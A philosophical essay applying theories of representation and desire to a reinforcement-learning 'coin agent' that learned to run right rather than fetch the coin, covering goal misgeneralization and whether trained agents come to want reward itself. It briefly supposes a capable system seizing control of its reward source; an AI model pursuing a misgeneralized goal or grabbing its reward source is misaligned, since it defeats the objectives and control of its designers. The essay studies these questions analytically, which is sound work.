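*The Teleological Theory of Representation*, the third chapter of Papineau's *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), distinguishes two patterns of explanation. One explains what an agent does:

- X desires G.
- X believes that doing F will produce G.
- So X does F.

The other explains why the agent gets a result:

- X desires G.
- X believes that a certain action will bring G about.
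- X's belief is true.
- So X gets G.

We can explain the behaviour without assuming that the belief and the desire are about anything. We could call them state 17 and state 42 and say that anyone in both states puts traps in the bay. But to explain the catch, we have to mention how the belief relates to the bay. According to Papineau, this is why it is worth ascribing contents to mental states at all.

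One could try to explain the catch in two steps without mentioning truth. The man's beliefs and desires made him put traps in the bay, and traps in that bay catch lobsters. Papineau accepts that such an explanation might always be possible, but he thinks it would hide what all such successes have in common.

Peter Godfrey-Smith has a different worry, similar to Shea's complaint about the sleeping pill. If we define content by success, we may no longer be able to use content to explain success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues that we still can. This seems right for a belief with many uses. The belief about lobsters could also lead someone to dive in the bay or to keep his toes out of it, so when we call it true, we are saying more than that the traps worked. The explanation is less informative for a state that only ever prompts one kind of action.

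### One equation with two unknowns

Success semantics explains truth in terms of satisfied desires, so it needs an account of what satisfies a desire. The obvious one mirrors the account of belief. A desire's satisfaction condition would be whatever is guaranteed to result from actions based on it, provided that the beliefs behind them are true. But Papineau points out that both definitions express the same principle:

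actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires they are aimed at

He compares this to solving one equation with two unknowns. If we know only that x + y = 10, then x could be 3 and y 7, or x could be 6 and y 4. Two things can be defined together if the definitions constrain each of them enough, but this principle only constrains how beliefs and desires fit each other.

Papineau adds that if one assignment of contents fits the principle, so does any other that swaps what the concepts refer to in the same way for beliefs and desires. Suppose Ann opens the left-hand tin because she wants tea and believes the tea is in it. If we swap tea and coffee throughout our description of her mind, she wants coffee and believes the coffee is in that tin. The principle still holds, because if the coffee were there, opening the tin would get her coffee.

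The coin agent is a simpler case of the same problem. Suppose the coin is on a ledge near the start of a level, and the agent runs past it to the far right. The table shows three ways to describe the agent, assuming for now that it has separate beliefs and desires.

| What it wants | What it believes about running right | Coin at the far right, as in training | Coin on the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
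| To touch the coin | It leads to the coin | Belief true, desire satisfied | Belief false, desire unsatisfied |
| To reach the far right | It leads to the far right | Belief true, desire satisfied | Belief true, desire satisfied |
| To touch the coin | It leads to the far right | Belief true, desire satisfied | Belief true, desire unsatisfied |

The principle counts against the last description, on which a true belief leads to failure. (Such an agent would also need the false belief that the coin was at the far right.) The other two descriptions fit the principle. Either the agent wanted the coin and wrongly believed that it was at the far right, or it wanted to reach the far right and correctly believed that running would get it there. To choose between them, we need an independent way to find out what the agent wanted.

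### Why desires come first

Papineau argues that the missing information comes from selection. Humans have a decision-making system whose function is to produce actions with biologically suitable results. Our desires vary because different results are suitable at different times, and our beliefs vary because the best way to get a given result also changes. A belief has no particular result of its own to produce. It helps to produce whatever result would satisfy the desire it is combined with, so selection favours beliefs "at one remove".

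This gives a procedure for finding the contents of both:

1. Find the result because of which selection favoured the desire. That result is what satisfies it.
2. Find the behaviour that the belief prompts when it combines with the desire.
3. Find the condition under which this behaviour produces the result. That is the belief's truth condition.

When a thirsty monkey sets off towards a stream, for example, its thirst has the function of getting water into its body. Walking to the stream does this if the stream has water in it, so the monkey believes that the stream has water in it.

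Desires come first only in the order of explanation. A desire can't do its job without true beliefs, just as the lungs can't supply the body with oxygen unless the heart pumps blood. Papineau also expects beliefs and desires to become distinct kinds of state at the same time in a developing mind. Desires are prior because beliefs are normally for satisfying desires, whereas desires are not normally for producing true beliefs.

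The procedure also requires us to choose one result from a chain, since water in the body leads to further benefits. Papineau's test is to ask what the desire would make us pursue even if we didn't believe it would lead to anything else. Someone who wants chocolate still wants it even if she stops believing it will do her any further good. The test is sensible for people, but it makes the priority of desires over beliefs less complete than it first appears. To apply it to the coin agent, we would have to know whether the agent would still head for the far right if it believed there was no coin there, but on Papineau's theory, we can't know what it believes until we know what it wants.

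In *Naturalistic Representation*, a review of an earlier book by Papineau, Devitt (1991) doubts that particular desires have functions. Hair plausibly has a function, but it is very implausible that each hair has its own. Similarly, the mechanism that forms desires might have a function even if the desire that the Redskins occasionally win does not. Papineau's claim is about types of desire, or the ability to form them, rather than single occurrences, which answers part of this objection. But Devitt also points out that many desires, like the desire to be rich and famous, are likely to remain unsatisfied, so it is hard to see how their satisfaction could have led to their selection.

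The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for new desires. Its example is someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. Probably no one has wanted this before, so the desire has no history of selection. Papineau can say that concepts get their contents from their role in older beliefs and desires and then combine in new ones, but the encyclopedia says he needs to show that this isn't an ad hoc exception. In *Teleosemantics*, he treats combination as a normal part of the theory. He doubts anyone had thought that old tables make good toothpicks until he wrote it down, and suggests that learning selected the simple concepts "table" and "toothpick". This is a better answer, but it means that most human desires don't get their contents directly from their own histories.

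### Beliefs that help by being false

Some beliefs seem to be useful because they are false. Papineau's example is the belief that one won't be injured in a battle that is about to start. Perhaps natural selection disposed people to believe this even when they were likely to be hurt, so that they would not flinch. If a belief's truth condition were the condition under which it was useful, this belief would be true in many cases where the believer was about to be injured, which is absurd.

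Papineau replies that such a belief has two purposes. Its normal purpose, like that of any belief, is to guide actions so that they satisfy desires, and its special purpose is to stop people from flinching. Only the normal purpose determines its content. His example is Cuthbert Coward, who would far rather stay unhurt than win. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he won't be injured, he may join the fight. If he is then wounded, the belief has served its special purpose, but he hasn't got what he wanted, because the belief was false.

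Papineau later made the same point about people who overestimate their social standing, since doing so might encourage them to be enterprising. If someone enters a popularity contest because she wants the $100 prize, believing that she is popular won't win it for her unless the belief is true. One trait can easily have two functions, as large earlobes would if they helped with both hearing and temperature control.

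The reply is convincing, but it works only for a state that has more than one use. Suppose training gave the coin agent a state that made it jump when an enemy was still four squares away, because early jumps were safer. If the state does nothing except trigger the jump, then by Papineau's procedure it represents the enemy as being at a distance where jumping works, and it is true. It could be a useful false belief that the enemy is closer only if the agent also used it for something that required the real distance, such as deciding where to land.

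### Many beliefs behind one action

Most actions depend on several beliefs. The lobster catcher also believes that his boat will float and that his traps are sound. So the truth of one belief guarantees success only if the others are also true, but a definition of truth that includes this condition is circular. Papineau's solution is to find the truth conditions of all an agent's beliefs together, like the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations. Each belief supplies one equation, in which its truth condition guarantees that the desire is satisfied if the other relevant beliefs are true.

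This works better for an agent whose beliefs combine with many different desires. A person's belief about a stream can guide her when she wants to drink, wash or fish, and a wrong guess about the belief's content is likely to conflict with what she does in one of these cases. The coin agent had one task throughout training, so we would have few equations. Even for people, more equations can't rule out the systematic swap of tea and coffee, so Papineau still needs selection.

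Devitt objects that true beliefs don't guarantee success, however many the agent has, because satisfying many desires depends on things outside its control. The coin agent might be right that the coin was at the far right and still get killed by a monster on the way. Papineau could answer that another of the agent's beliefs was false, namely that running right would bring it to the coin. But then the agent inferred a false belief about how to get the coin from a true belief about where it was, so its inference was bad.

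Papineau therefore has to assume that the agent reasons validly, and validity is usually defined in terms of truth. He deals with this by giving the inference mechanism a biological purpose too, which is to produce true beliefs from true ones. This adds a third unknown to the coin case, because the agent may have wanted the coin and correctly registered that it was on the ledge, but reasoned badly in choosing a move. The principle can't exclude this description, because it applies only when the agent reasons validly.

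Other philosophers have tried to repair success semantics. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) examines revised versions by Bence Nanay and by Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel, and considers the theory's problems unsolved.

### Success by luck

A false belief can also lead to success by accident. Suppose the stream that the thirsty monkey is heading for has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool halfway there. Its thirst has fulfilled its function, but its belief was false. Papineau's principle allows for this because a truth condition has to guarantee success for every belief of that type, not just accompany success on one occasion. He compares this to a case in which an insect's camouflage delights a child, and the child's laughter scares away a bird. The insect survives, but not because its camouflage hid it.

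When researchers placed coins at random, the coin agent touched some of them on its way to the right. If it wanted the coin and believed that the coin was at the far right, it succeeded by luck in these runs, as the monkey did on its walk. Such runs were probably common, since a simple program that only moved right got nearly as many coins as the agent tested by Armstrong and colleagues. So we can't infer from a successful run that the agent's belief was true. An agent that only wanted to reach the far right would have touched the same coins as a side effect.

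### The desire that goes away

Success semanticists can supply the missing account of desire without using selection as Papineau does. Some think that we can already identify what a desire aims at using everyday notions, or that we can explain aims by their contribution to psychological or bodily equilibrium. Neither suggestion helps much with the coin agent, because people disagree about how the everyday notions apply to it, and it has no body to keep in balance.

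According to the extinction theory, a more definite proposal that goes back to Bertrand Russell, a desire is for whatever makes it go away, as eating makes hunger go away. An obvious difficulty is that a hard punch in the stomach can also get rid of a desire to eat. Papineau gives two further counterexamples. Eating salted peanuts tends to make people want more of them, so satisfying a desire can strengthen it. And people who can't reach some grapes may decide that the grapes are sour and stop wanting them, so a desire can disappear because it was not satisfied.

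Whyte's version can deal with the punch and the grapes. He starts with what he calls basic desires, and requires that a satisfying result both remove the desire and reinforce the behaviour that led to it. Someone who gets punched, or who gives up on the grapes, doesn't become more likely to act the same way next time. The peanuts are harder. Whyte could perhaps say that each peanut satisfies one desire and then causes another, but he would then need a way to count desires that doesn't depend on what they are for.

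Whyte himself saw other problems. If someone slips cherries into a woman's handbag without her noticing, she has the cherries she wanted, but her desire doesn't go away. Imitation cherries could remove her desire for real ones and reinforce her habit of buying them. His solution was that the result must remain satisfying however much her perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we can't decide what counts as an improvement without assuming what the woman wants. If any increase in what the woman can tell apart counted, so would the ability to see subatomic particles, which seems irrelevant to whether she wants cherries. Sharper senses might also change her desires, for instance by making her fussy about acidity.

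Chandler argues that even if Whyte could fix the contents of basic desires, he couldn't use them to fix the contents of beliefs. A belief's truth condition has to guarantee the success of every desire the belief might serve, so we need to know what satisfies all those desires, not just the basic ones. If we know only what satisfies someone's hunger, a belief that sends her to a bowl of fruit might mean only that the bowl contains something edible. To show that it means there are cherries in the bowl, we might have to consider what happens when she wants to paint cherries or plant the stones, and these desires are probably not basic. Papineau faces a similar problem if only some desires have their own histories of selection.

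The extinction theory gives an odd result for the coin agent. Touching a coin always stopped the running, but only because the program ended the episode, which also stopped everything else the agent was doing. This is more like the punch than the meal. Reaching the far right doesn't seem to have satisfied the agent either, since it kept going when researchers made the wall permeable. Perhaps it just wanted to move right, but that desire would never go away while there was room to run, so we couldn't use the theory to work out what the desire was for.

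### What training would have to add

Papineau's first step can identify what the coin agent wanted only if the network contains something that works as a desire. His own account of why desires vary makes this doubtful, because the agent's reward never varied.

The coin agent may be more like a frog. Papineau says that frogs seem to have no integrated system in which belief-like states serve desires. A frog uses one channel of visual information to guide its tongue and another to avoid obstacles, and damage to its visual system can disrupt one ability without the other. We could still assign a content to whatever makes the agent run, as Papineau does for the frog's prey-catching system, but the agent might be running because of a single state rather than a desire combined with a false belief.

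If the agent does have a desire, training must also have favoured it because of one result rather than the other, and the record of successful runs can't show which. Devitt raises a general form of this problem when he asks which of the many ways we can describe any result of a desire gives the desire's content.

However, only the coin produced the reward. If producing the reward is what matters, Papineau's procedure implies that the agent wanted the coin, and so had a false belief when the coin was on the ledge. But his notion of a specific function favours the most immediate effect, and reaching the far right might be more immediate than touching the coin, since the agent got to the coin by going right. So his theory gives a definite answer only if we can decide whether immediacy or producing the reward takes priority.

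Deciding that the agent wanted the coin would not by itself change what we should expect it to do. If nothing can correct its belief that the coin is at the far right, it will run past the ledge just as it would if it wanted the far right. An agent that wanted the coin would behave differently from one that wanted the far right only if it could learn where the coin was.

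## Reward as what fixes an agent's goal

Papineau's theory doesn't settle how much it matters that only the coin produced the reward. Other philosophers make reward central to their accounts of desire, and on their theories we find out what an agent wants by looking at what its learning responds to. The coin agent might have wanted the coin itself, the reward signal that followed it, or high cumulative reward over a whole episode, even though we know exactly what the program rewarded.

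### Dretske and the result that reinforces behaviour

Fred Dretske's theory of desire is part of his account of how reasons explain behaviour. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the account's main distinction, between triggering and structuring causes, with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees. The triggering cause is the fall in temperature. The structuring cause is somebody having set up the system so that this fall starts the heater rather than the washing machine. Dretske thinks that when we ask for someone's reasons, we are asking for a structuring cause.

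In an animal, learning links internal states to behavior. Suppose a rat has an internal state that indicates a lever in front of it, and pressing the lever produces food. The food strengthens the link between the state and the pressing. For Dretske, a pure desire for a result R is the tendency to form such links when R follows the behavior. If food has this effect on the rat and a flash of light doesn't, the rat desires food but not flashes.

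This theory can distinguish the coin from the right-hand end, although the two always went together in training. If a training level had put the coin on a ledge near the start, touching it would have strengthened the moves that led to it, whereas reaching the far right without it would have brought no reward. So the reinforcing result was touching the coin, not reaching the right-hand end, even though the agent never met such a level.

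It is harder to separate the coin from the reward signal. The coin affected the weights only through the number 10. If a fault in the program had produced a 10 with no coin nearby, the algorithm would have strengthened the preceding moves just as much. Strictly, then, the signal reinforced the moves. One could reply that the coin usually caused the signal, but that again requires choosing one link in a chain of causes, as with the frog.

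The theory also has trouble with the runs we most want to explain, which happen after training. Once engineers freeze an agent's weights, the agent no longer has any tendency to form links, so by Dretske's definition it has no pure desires. We could say that the coin agent had desires during training and only habits afterwards. This may well be fair, but it means that the agent wanted nothing when it ran past the coin.

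Ludwig objects more generally that reinforcement links one internal state to one kind of movement, while what a belief makes someone do depends on everything else he believes and wants. A man who thinks you have insulted him may do nothing, hit you, or start planning to embarrass you in public. If learning recruited the state to cause one of these responses, that history doesn't explain why it causes a different one next week. Ludwig makes the point about beliefs and thinks similar criticisms apply to desires. The objection is a serious problem for Dretske's account of people, though probably less so for an agent that only ever had one task.

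### The corner shop

In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau considers the proposal that a desire is satisfied by whatever result reinforces the behaviour it prompted. He objects that people often get what they want without any reinforcement of the means. He has satisfied his desire for chocolate many times by going to the corner shop, but he has no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. His belief that the shop sells chocolate is enough to make him go there next time.

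Papineau regards reinforcement as a relatively primitive alternative to means-end reasoning. An animal that can't work out that X leads to its goal G can still benefit from the connection if it acquires a derived desire for X itself. Humans can work such things out, so automatic reinforcement would be unnecessary for them and might do harm.

A defender of Dretske could reply that reinforcement needn't produce a desire for the shop. It might only make Papineau more likely to go there when he wants chocolate, and he may not notice this. But his belief about the shop already explains why he goes, so we would need independent evidence that reinforcement also happened. The objection seems to work against reinforcement as a theory of human desires in general.

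The coin agent probably couldn't reason from a belief about where the coin was, so it could benefit from the link between going right and getting coins only through reinforcement. If Papineau is right about what reinforcement does in simple creatures, the agent acquired a derived desire for going right. It would be like someone who has come to enjoy walking to the corner shop and keeps going after the shop has stopped selling chocolate. On Dretske's theory, by contrast, the coin or the signal is the object of the desire because it did the reinforcing.

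### Schroeder and desire as a way of learning

Timothy Schroeder turned Dretske's suggestion into a complete theory of desire. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. People usually pursue what they desire and enjoy getting it, but Schroeder treats the pursuit and enjoyment as effects of desire, not as part of what it is. He thinks the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system does this learning in humans and is the common cause of the actions, the pleasures and some of the thoughts we associate with desire.

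Pober compares a desire of this kind to a light bulb with a switch. Representing the desired thing flips the switch, and the lit bulb stands for the brain producing a learning signal. The bulb still exists when it is off, and likewise a person can still want something while asleep.

The theory easily covers desires that action can't serve, such as wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. It also implies something many people find hard to accept, that a creature that could neither act nor feel could desire sunny days if it could represent them and learn in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that learning-based theories are the least credible of those it covers before we look at the evidence.

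That consequence appeals to anyone asking about machines. *Can Machines Have Desires?* (Tan, 2019), a senior thesis at Brown University, argues that reward doesn't require pleasure. In one study Tan cites, people in hospital with a heroin addiction would press a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, even though they got no pleasure from this dose and had rated it as worthless. They wouldn't do the same for saline.

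Tan then applies Schroeder's theory to an actor-critic learner that balances a pole on a moving cart. The actor pushes the cart forwards or backwards. The critic predicts the reward V for each push, and the program returns the actual reward r. Learning depends on the difference between them:

δ = r − V

If the critic predicted 0.6 and the reward was 1, δ is 0.4. The critic raises its prediction, and the actor becomes more likely to make the same push in similar circumstances.

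Tan uses Nicholas Shea's more recent theory of representation to show that these numbers represent something. The trained system keeps the pole up whichever way it starts to tip, feedback made this behaviour stable, and δ is useful only because it matches the gap between predicted and actual reward. Tan concludes that the system represents r as a reward, and so can plausibly have desires.

The argument reasonably supports the claim that something in the learner plays the role of reward. But Schroeder's definition also needs an object p, and one would have expected p to be that the pole stays up. If p is instead r itself, every actor-critic learner has the same desire, whatever game it plays. The coin agent and the maze-running mouse would both want r, which wouldn't help us predict where either will go.

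A more specific desire would require a representation of the coin that helped produce the learning signal. According to Pober, an animal's reward system computes reward from the animal's own representations of its surroundings. The coin agent's reward came from the game program, which registered the touch directly. Whether the network represented the coin made no difference to the reward it got for a given run. Applied strictly, Schroeder's theory therefore implies that the agent had no desire for the coin. It had one only if we count the reward function as part of the agent, which seems hard to justify because the designers wrote that function and could replace it.

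The critic is at least inside the trained system, and it matters more on Pober's revised theory, which identifies desires with the reward system's predictions rather than its response to rewards already received. His example is Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. On the original theory, she seems to have wanted frog legs before she tasted any. On the revised theory, she started to want them only once she had learned to expect something good from them.

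On this account, the coin agent instead wanted to be at the end of the level, because its critic rated that place highest with or without a coin. However, the actor ran straight past the end when the wall was permeable. Pober intends desires to be the states that underlie motivation, but the critic's predictions don't seem to have controlled the agent's movements by that stage.

### Butlin on functions and goals

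Patrick Butlin, in *Machine learning, functions and goals*, also starts from Dretske, who thought that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because of what that state indicates. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets would qualify. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, would too. In training, it gave a probability for each category, and the algorithm then adjusted its weights to bring its answer closer to the correct label. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when it was in a state that correlated with pandas, but few people would say that it was pursuing a goal.

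Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. Nobody gave DQN the correct move. Its moves affected what appeared on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answer about one picture didn't affect which picture came next. To play well, DQN had to learn which moves would put it in a position to score later.

It did this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward it could expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, the algorithm adjusted the estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error:

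R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and a′ is the best action there according to its current estimates. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose all the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment is half the error. An agent opens a door, which earns nothing, and then picks up a prize worth 10. The error for picking up the prize is 10, so the estimate for that action rises to 5. The next time the agent opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. Because of the prize, the agent will now prefer opening the door, which earns nothing itself, to an action that earns 1 immediately and leads to no further reward.

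Butlin's argument that DQN has a goal and AlexNet doesn't runs roughly as follows:

1. If learning stabilizes a feature of a system because of the feature's effects, the feature has the function of producing those effects.
2. AlexNet's weights have functions in this sense, but functions aren't enough for goals. A heart has a function and no goals.
3. Reinforcement learning uses information about how outputs lead to later inputs and rewards, and it changes the system in ways that tend to increase reward over an episode.
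4. We can therefore explain many of the system's outputs by their contribution to reward over an episode.
5. Only the whole system interacts with the environment over an episode, so this explanation attributes a goal to the whole system and not to a part of it.

The coin agent passes this test. Butlin accepts even Monte Carlo control, a simple method that averages the total reward that followed each action and needs no representation of where the action led. The method qualifies because its learning process is sensitive to instrumental value, which is an action's contribution to later reward.

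Butlin prefers to say that an output is an action because of the process that led to it, so an agent that has stopped learning is still an agent. He also considers the alternative that an agent must still be able to learn, which would mean that freezing its weights ends its agency. On Butlin's view, a system becomes an agent gradually as learning comes to explain more of what it does. His view avoids the awkward result that Dretske's definition gave for the coin agent's later runs.

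Suppose we record what the coin agent does on many screens and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The mimic runs past the same coins on the same levels. By the same reasoning, according to Butlin, the mimic is not an agent and has no goal, because its training only compared single outputs with correct answers. Instrumental value explains the mimic's behaviour only indirectly, through the source of its training data.

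This resembles the verdict on Swampman, which Butlin also accepts. The mimic's case is less clear, because it has a history that includes the coin agent's rewards. On Millikan's theory, the mimic might have a goal, because a copy can have a function if the effects of the original explain why someone copied it. Even if the coin agent has a goal and its mimic lacks one, knowing this doesn't help us predict what they do, because they do the same things.

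Butlin considers the alternative of defining actions by the reasoning that immediately precedes them. He objects that this definition can't distinguish AlexNet from DQN, because neither does much reasoning before it responds. His objection is persuasive only if we are already confident that the two differ in an important way once training has finished.

### Whether a trained agent wants reward

Butlin defines actions as outputs selected for their contribution to cumulative reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should not generally expect trained systems to get reward in any way they can, perhaps by seizing control of its source, as a clever system might if cumulative reward were its goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward.

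Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the tendencies that led to this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner asks why it would then want to press the button, since training has never reinforced any interest in it. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting rubbish away, so a robot that cared about putting rubbish away would have a reason not to press it.

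Training selects agents for getting high reward, but this gives no more reason to expect them to want reward than to want anything else that always accompanies it. Turner points out that if reward arrives exactly when the agent reaches a certain object, training selects just as strongly for reaching that object. If the object is also the only red one, training selects for reaching red things as well.

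Theorems also show that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems depend on conditions that real agents don't meet. Value iteration, for example, passes value back from every state, however remote. If taking a drug on the other side of the world would be hugely rewarding, value iteration would send the agent there. People who have never tried the drug aren't driven to seek it in this way, because people don't explore every possible action, and neither do agents trained in the real world.

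Turner limits the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and Proximal Policy Optimization, including the one Langosco and colleagues used. The coin agent supports him, but it is an easy case because it never observed its reward and so had little opportunity to form a goal about reward. The agent that followed the anti-expert is a better test because it could observe its losses but kept following. It may never have learned to use that information, but it wasn't a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

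His conclusions about more intelligent agents are speculative, and he describes part of his model as weakly held. He concedes that training on a broad range of tasks might encourage an agent to focus on reward. This seems important because if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, reward may be one of the few things its successes have in common.

Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "goal" for both target states and success metrics. A target state is a state that an agent's actions aim at, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is a quantity that measures how valuable a state is, such as the reward signal that the ice cream causes. One can agree with Turner that reward is rarely a target state and still hold that reward is a success metric, and that agents acquire their target states by optimizing for it.

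The best argument for keeping reward as a goal in this second sense concerns agents that never stop learning. Suppose such an agent has ten runs left. A route it knows earns 6 every time, and a new route is equally likely to earn 10 every time or 0 every time. The new route has an expected value of only 5 per run, but if the agent tries it once and then sticks with whichever route is better, its expected total is 77, compared with 60 for staying on the old route. To work this out, the agent has to weigh what it might learn against what it already has, which requires a common scale of value.

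Animals seem to compare very different options on such a scale. The coin agent didn't need one, because during training it explored by choosing actions partly at random. The reward was a success metric for the algorithm that changed the agent, but it isn't obvious that it was ever one for the agent itself. Once the weights were frozen, the agent kept only whatever target state it had acquired.

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx 2026) argues that, in living creatures, it may be impossible for one thing to be both the teaching signal and the agent's ultimate goal. Reward is supposed to be both, but a teaching signal has to be simple. If reward is the innate signal that food or sex triggers, then science and love are only ways to get more of that signal, and the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces it.

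Some researchers identify reward with the satisfaction of goals that a person has acquired, such as proving a famous conjecture. De Font-Reaulx raises two problems for this view. First, people seem to acquire new goals by learning, but learning needs a target, and on this view only an existing goal can supply one. Second, proving a conjecture plays a very different role in someone's mind from the taste of calories, so it is odd to treat both as the same kind of signal.

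The regress also raises a difficulty for Schroeder, who has to explain how a person comes to treat something new as a reward. He could say that the first desires are innate and that later ones develop from them, but he would still have to explain how something people first want as a means becomes a reward in its own right. The regress doesn't arise for the coin agent, because its programmers supplied the reward.

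De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and maximize. Similarly, retinal signals are evidence about an object's distance, and the mind estimates the distance, not the signals. Someone who knows that a pleasure is artificial can discount it, as she would an optical illusion. But if the reward signal is systematically misleading, learning goes wrong. For example, a creature whose basic value depends on healthy eating won't learn to eat well if its reward signal tracks sugar.

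### What each view implies about the coin agent

Applied to the coin agent, these views disagree about what it wanted and about whether freezing its weights made a difference.

| View | What the coin agent wanted | After its weights were frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | The coin or, strictly, the reward signal | It wanted nothing |
| Schroeder | The coin, if the reward function is part of the agent; otherwise nothing | It wanted nothing |
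| Pober | To be at the end of the level | Unclear, since the actor no longer needed the critic |
| Tan | The reward signal | Unclear, since the signal no longer taught it anything |
| Butlin | High cumulative reward | The same |
| Turner | Whatever training had reinforced, perhaps going right | The same |
| Target states and success metrics | Its target state was apparently to go right; reward was the metric | Only the target state remained |
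| De Font-Reaulx | High cumulative reward, if it was an ideal learner | It could gain no new evidence of value |

The last entry in the middle column needs the condition about ideal learners because the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning describes an ideal agent. In that mathematics, the reward is both the signal used to train the agent and the quantity it should maximize. The coin agent fell well short of the ideal as soon as the coins moved.

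Butlin and Turner disagree less than the table suggests. For Butlin, a goal is a standard for judging a system's actions, and the coin agent did badly by its standard when it missed the coin. He says he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or to act for a goal instead of from habit. Turner is concerned with the dispositions that training leaves behind. An agent can be subject to the standard of earning reward without being disposed to seek reward as such, and we need to know its dispositions to predict where it will run.

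## What was selected when two goals always coincided

Dretske, Papineau and Millikan all explain an agent's goals by its history, but throughout the coin agent's training the coin was always at the right-hand end. A program that rewarded the agent for reaching the end instead of the coin would provably have produced exactly the same agent, so it is hard to see how training could have given the agent one goal rather than the other.

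### Two rewards, one set of weights

Policy-gradient training adjusts the weights to increase the expected return. Let τ be a path, meaning everything that happens in one episode. Let P(τ) be its probability given the current weights, and let R(τ) be its return. Then

∇ E[R(τ)] = E[R(τ) × ∇ log P(τ)]

where E stands for the average over all the paths the agent might take. The equation holds because the gradient of P(τ) equals P(τ) times the gradient of its logarithm. P(τ) is itself a product of the probabilities of the agent's moves and of the game's responses to them. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the game's responses drop out because they don't depend on the weights. What remains is the sum over moves in the REINFORCE formula. The computer can't average over every possible path, so it uses the ones the agent actually takes.

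The reward function therefore affects training only through what it pays on those paths. Take two reward functions. One pays 10 for touching the coin, and the other pays 10 for reaching the spot at the far right where every training level has its coin. Train one agent with each, and give both runs the same random seed, so that they share their starting weights, their levels and their random draws. Then:

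1. Both agents start with the same weights, so they take the same first path.
2. The two functions pay the same amount at the same moment on that path, so both agents get the same update.
3. Their weights are therefore still the same, and the argument repeats for every later episode.

The two networks are identical at the end of training. The more elaborate algorithm that Langosco and colleagues used does not change this, because its critic also learns only from what happens on the paths taken.

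The proof applies to any reward function that gives the same rewards on those paths, including one that rewards collecting coins on the training levels and falling into lava on all others. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, lists more natural rivals, such as picking up the coin and going to the end, just going to the end, or always travelling right. Its guess is that training favours the simplest goal, because a goal that takes fewer parameters to encode leaves more parameters free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it. This is reasonable, but it concerns which network training is likely to find, and training would have found the same network with either reward function.

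Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training condition. A training method that could produce any agent that is optimal in such an environment may therefore produce one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. This result is limited because real training methods are more likely to produce some optimal agents than others. The equal-updates proof doesn't assume that training could produce any optimal agent, or even that the agent is successful, but it requires the two rewards to match on every path, including the clumsy early ones. If the agent had once hit the end wall above the coin without touching the coin, a reward for touching the wall would have produced a different update from a reward for touching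 the coin.

Teleosemantics can give the two agents different goals, whereas any theory on which goals depend only on the weights must give them the same one. Defenders of teleosemantics already accept that Swampman and his double can differ in what they want, so they can say the same about two identical networks whose histories differ in the relevant way.

### Selection of and selection for

The two histories differ in what caused the reward. In the real training, the program gave the reward because the agent touched a coin, and the right-hand end was only where the coin happened to be. This difference is the best reply to the equal-updates argument, and philosophers of biology have a distinction that describes it.

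Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says that there is selection *of* a trait when individuals with the trait are fitter on average than those without it. There is selection *for* the trait only when having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. He illustrates this with a sorting toy. *From Toys to Games* describes the original toy as holding balls of different sizes and colours, with platforms that have holes of different widths. In Jerry Fodor's retelling, the toy is a filter with round holes, and all the round marbles are red. Only red marbles get through, but the toy selects for roundness, because a green round marble would have got through too.

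Fodor argued that only a mind that does the selecting or general laws about which traits are fitter could make claims about "selection for" true. Sober points out that Fodor himself explains the toy by its mechanism, without appealing to either, and that nature has mechanisms too. Sober seems right, and the point is even clearer for trained agents, because engineers can read the mechanism and see that it checked for coins.

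Artiga (2011) writes in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that arguments based on this distinction are the most common reply to the charge that teleosemantics leaves content indeterminate, although Goode and Griffiths attacked them in a famous paper. In the coin case, the reply rules out falling into lava as the goal, because lava never helped to produce a reward. It is less useful for deciding whether the goal is to reach the coin or the right-hand end.

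Selection acts on traits, and the coin is not a trait of the agent. The relevant traits are tendencies in the network, such as a tendency to seek coins or to run right. Sober's definition compares a trait with the alternatives that are present. Seeking coins and running right would have earned the same reward on every training level, so training favoured both over wandering about but neither over the other. If the agent in fact tended to run right, then running right caused it to touch coins and so caused the reward. In that case, there was selection for running right, not just selection of it.

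The other is that knowing a fact about the filter may tell us nothing more about what passed through it. Suppose a second toy uses a colour sensor and lets only red marbles through. It would pass the same marbles from the same batch. Someone who knows which toy she has knows what it selected for, but this won't help her predict how the marbles will roll. Similarly, knowing that the program checked for coins doesn't help us predict where the agent will run, because either program would have produced the same network.

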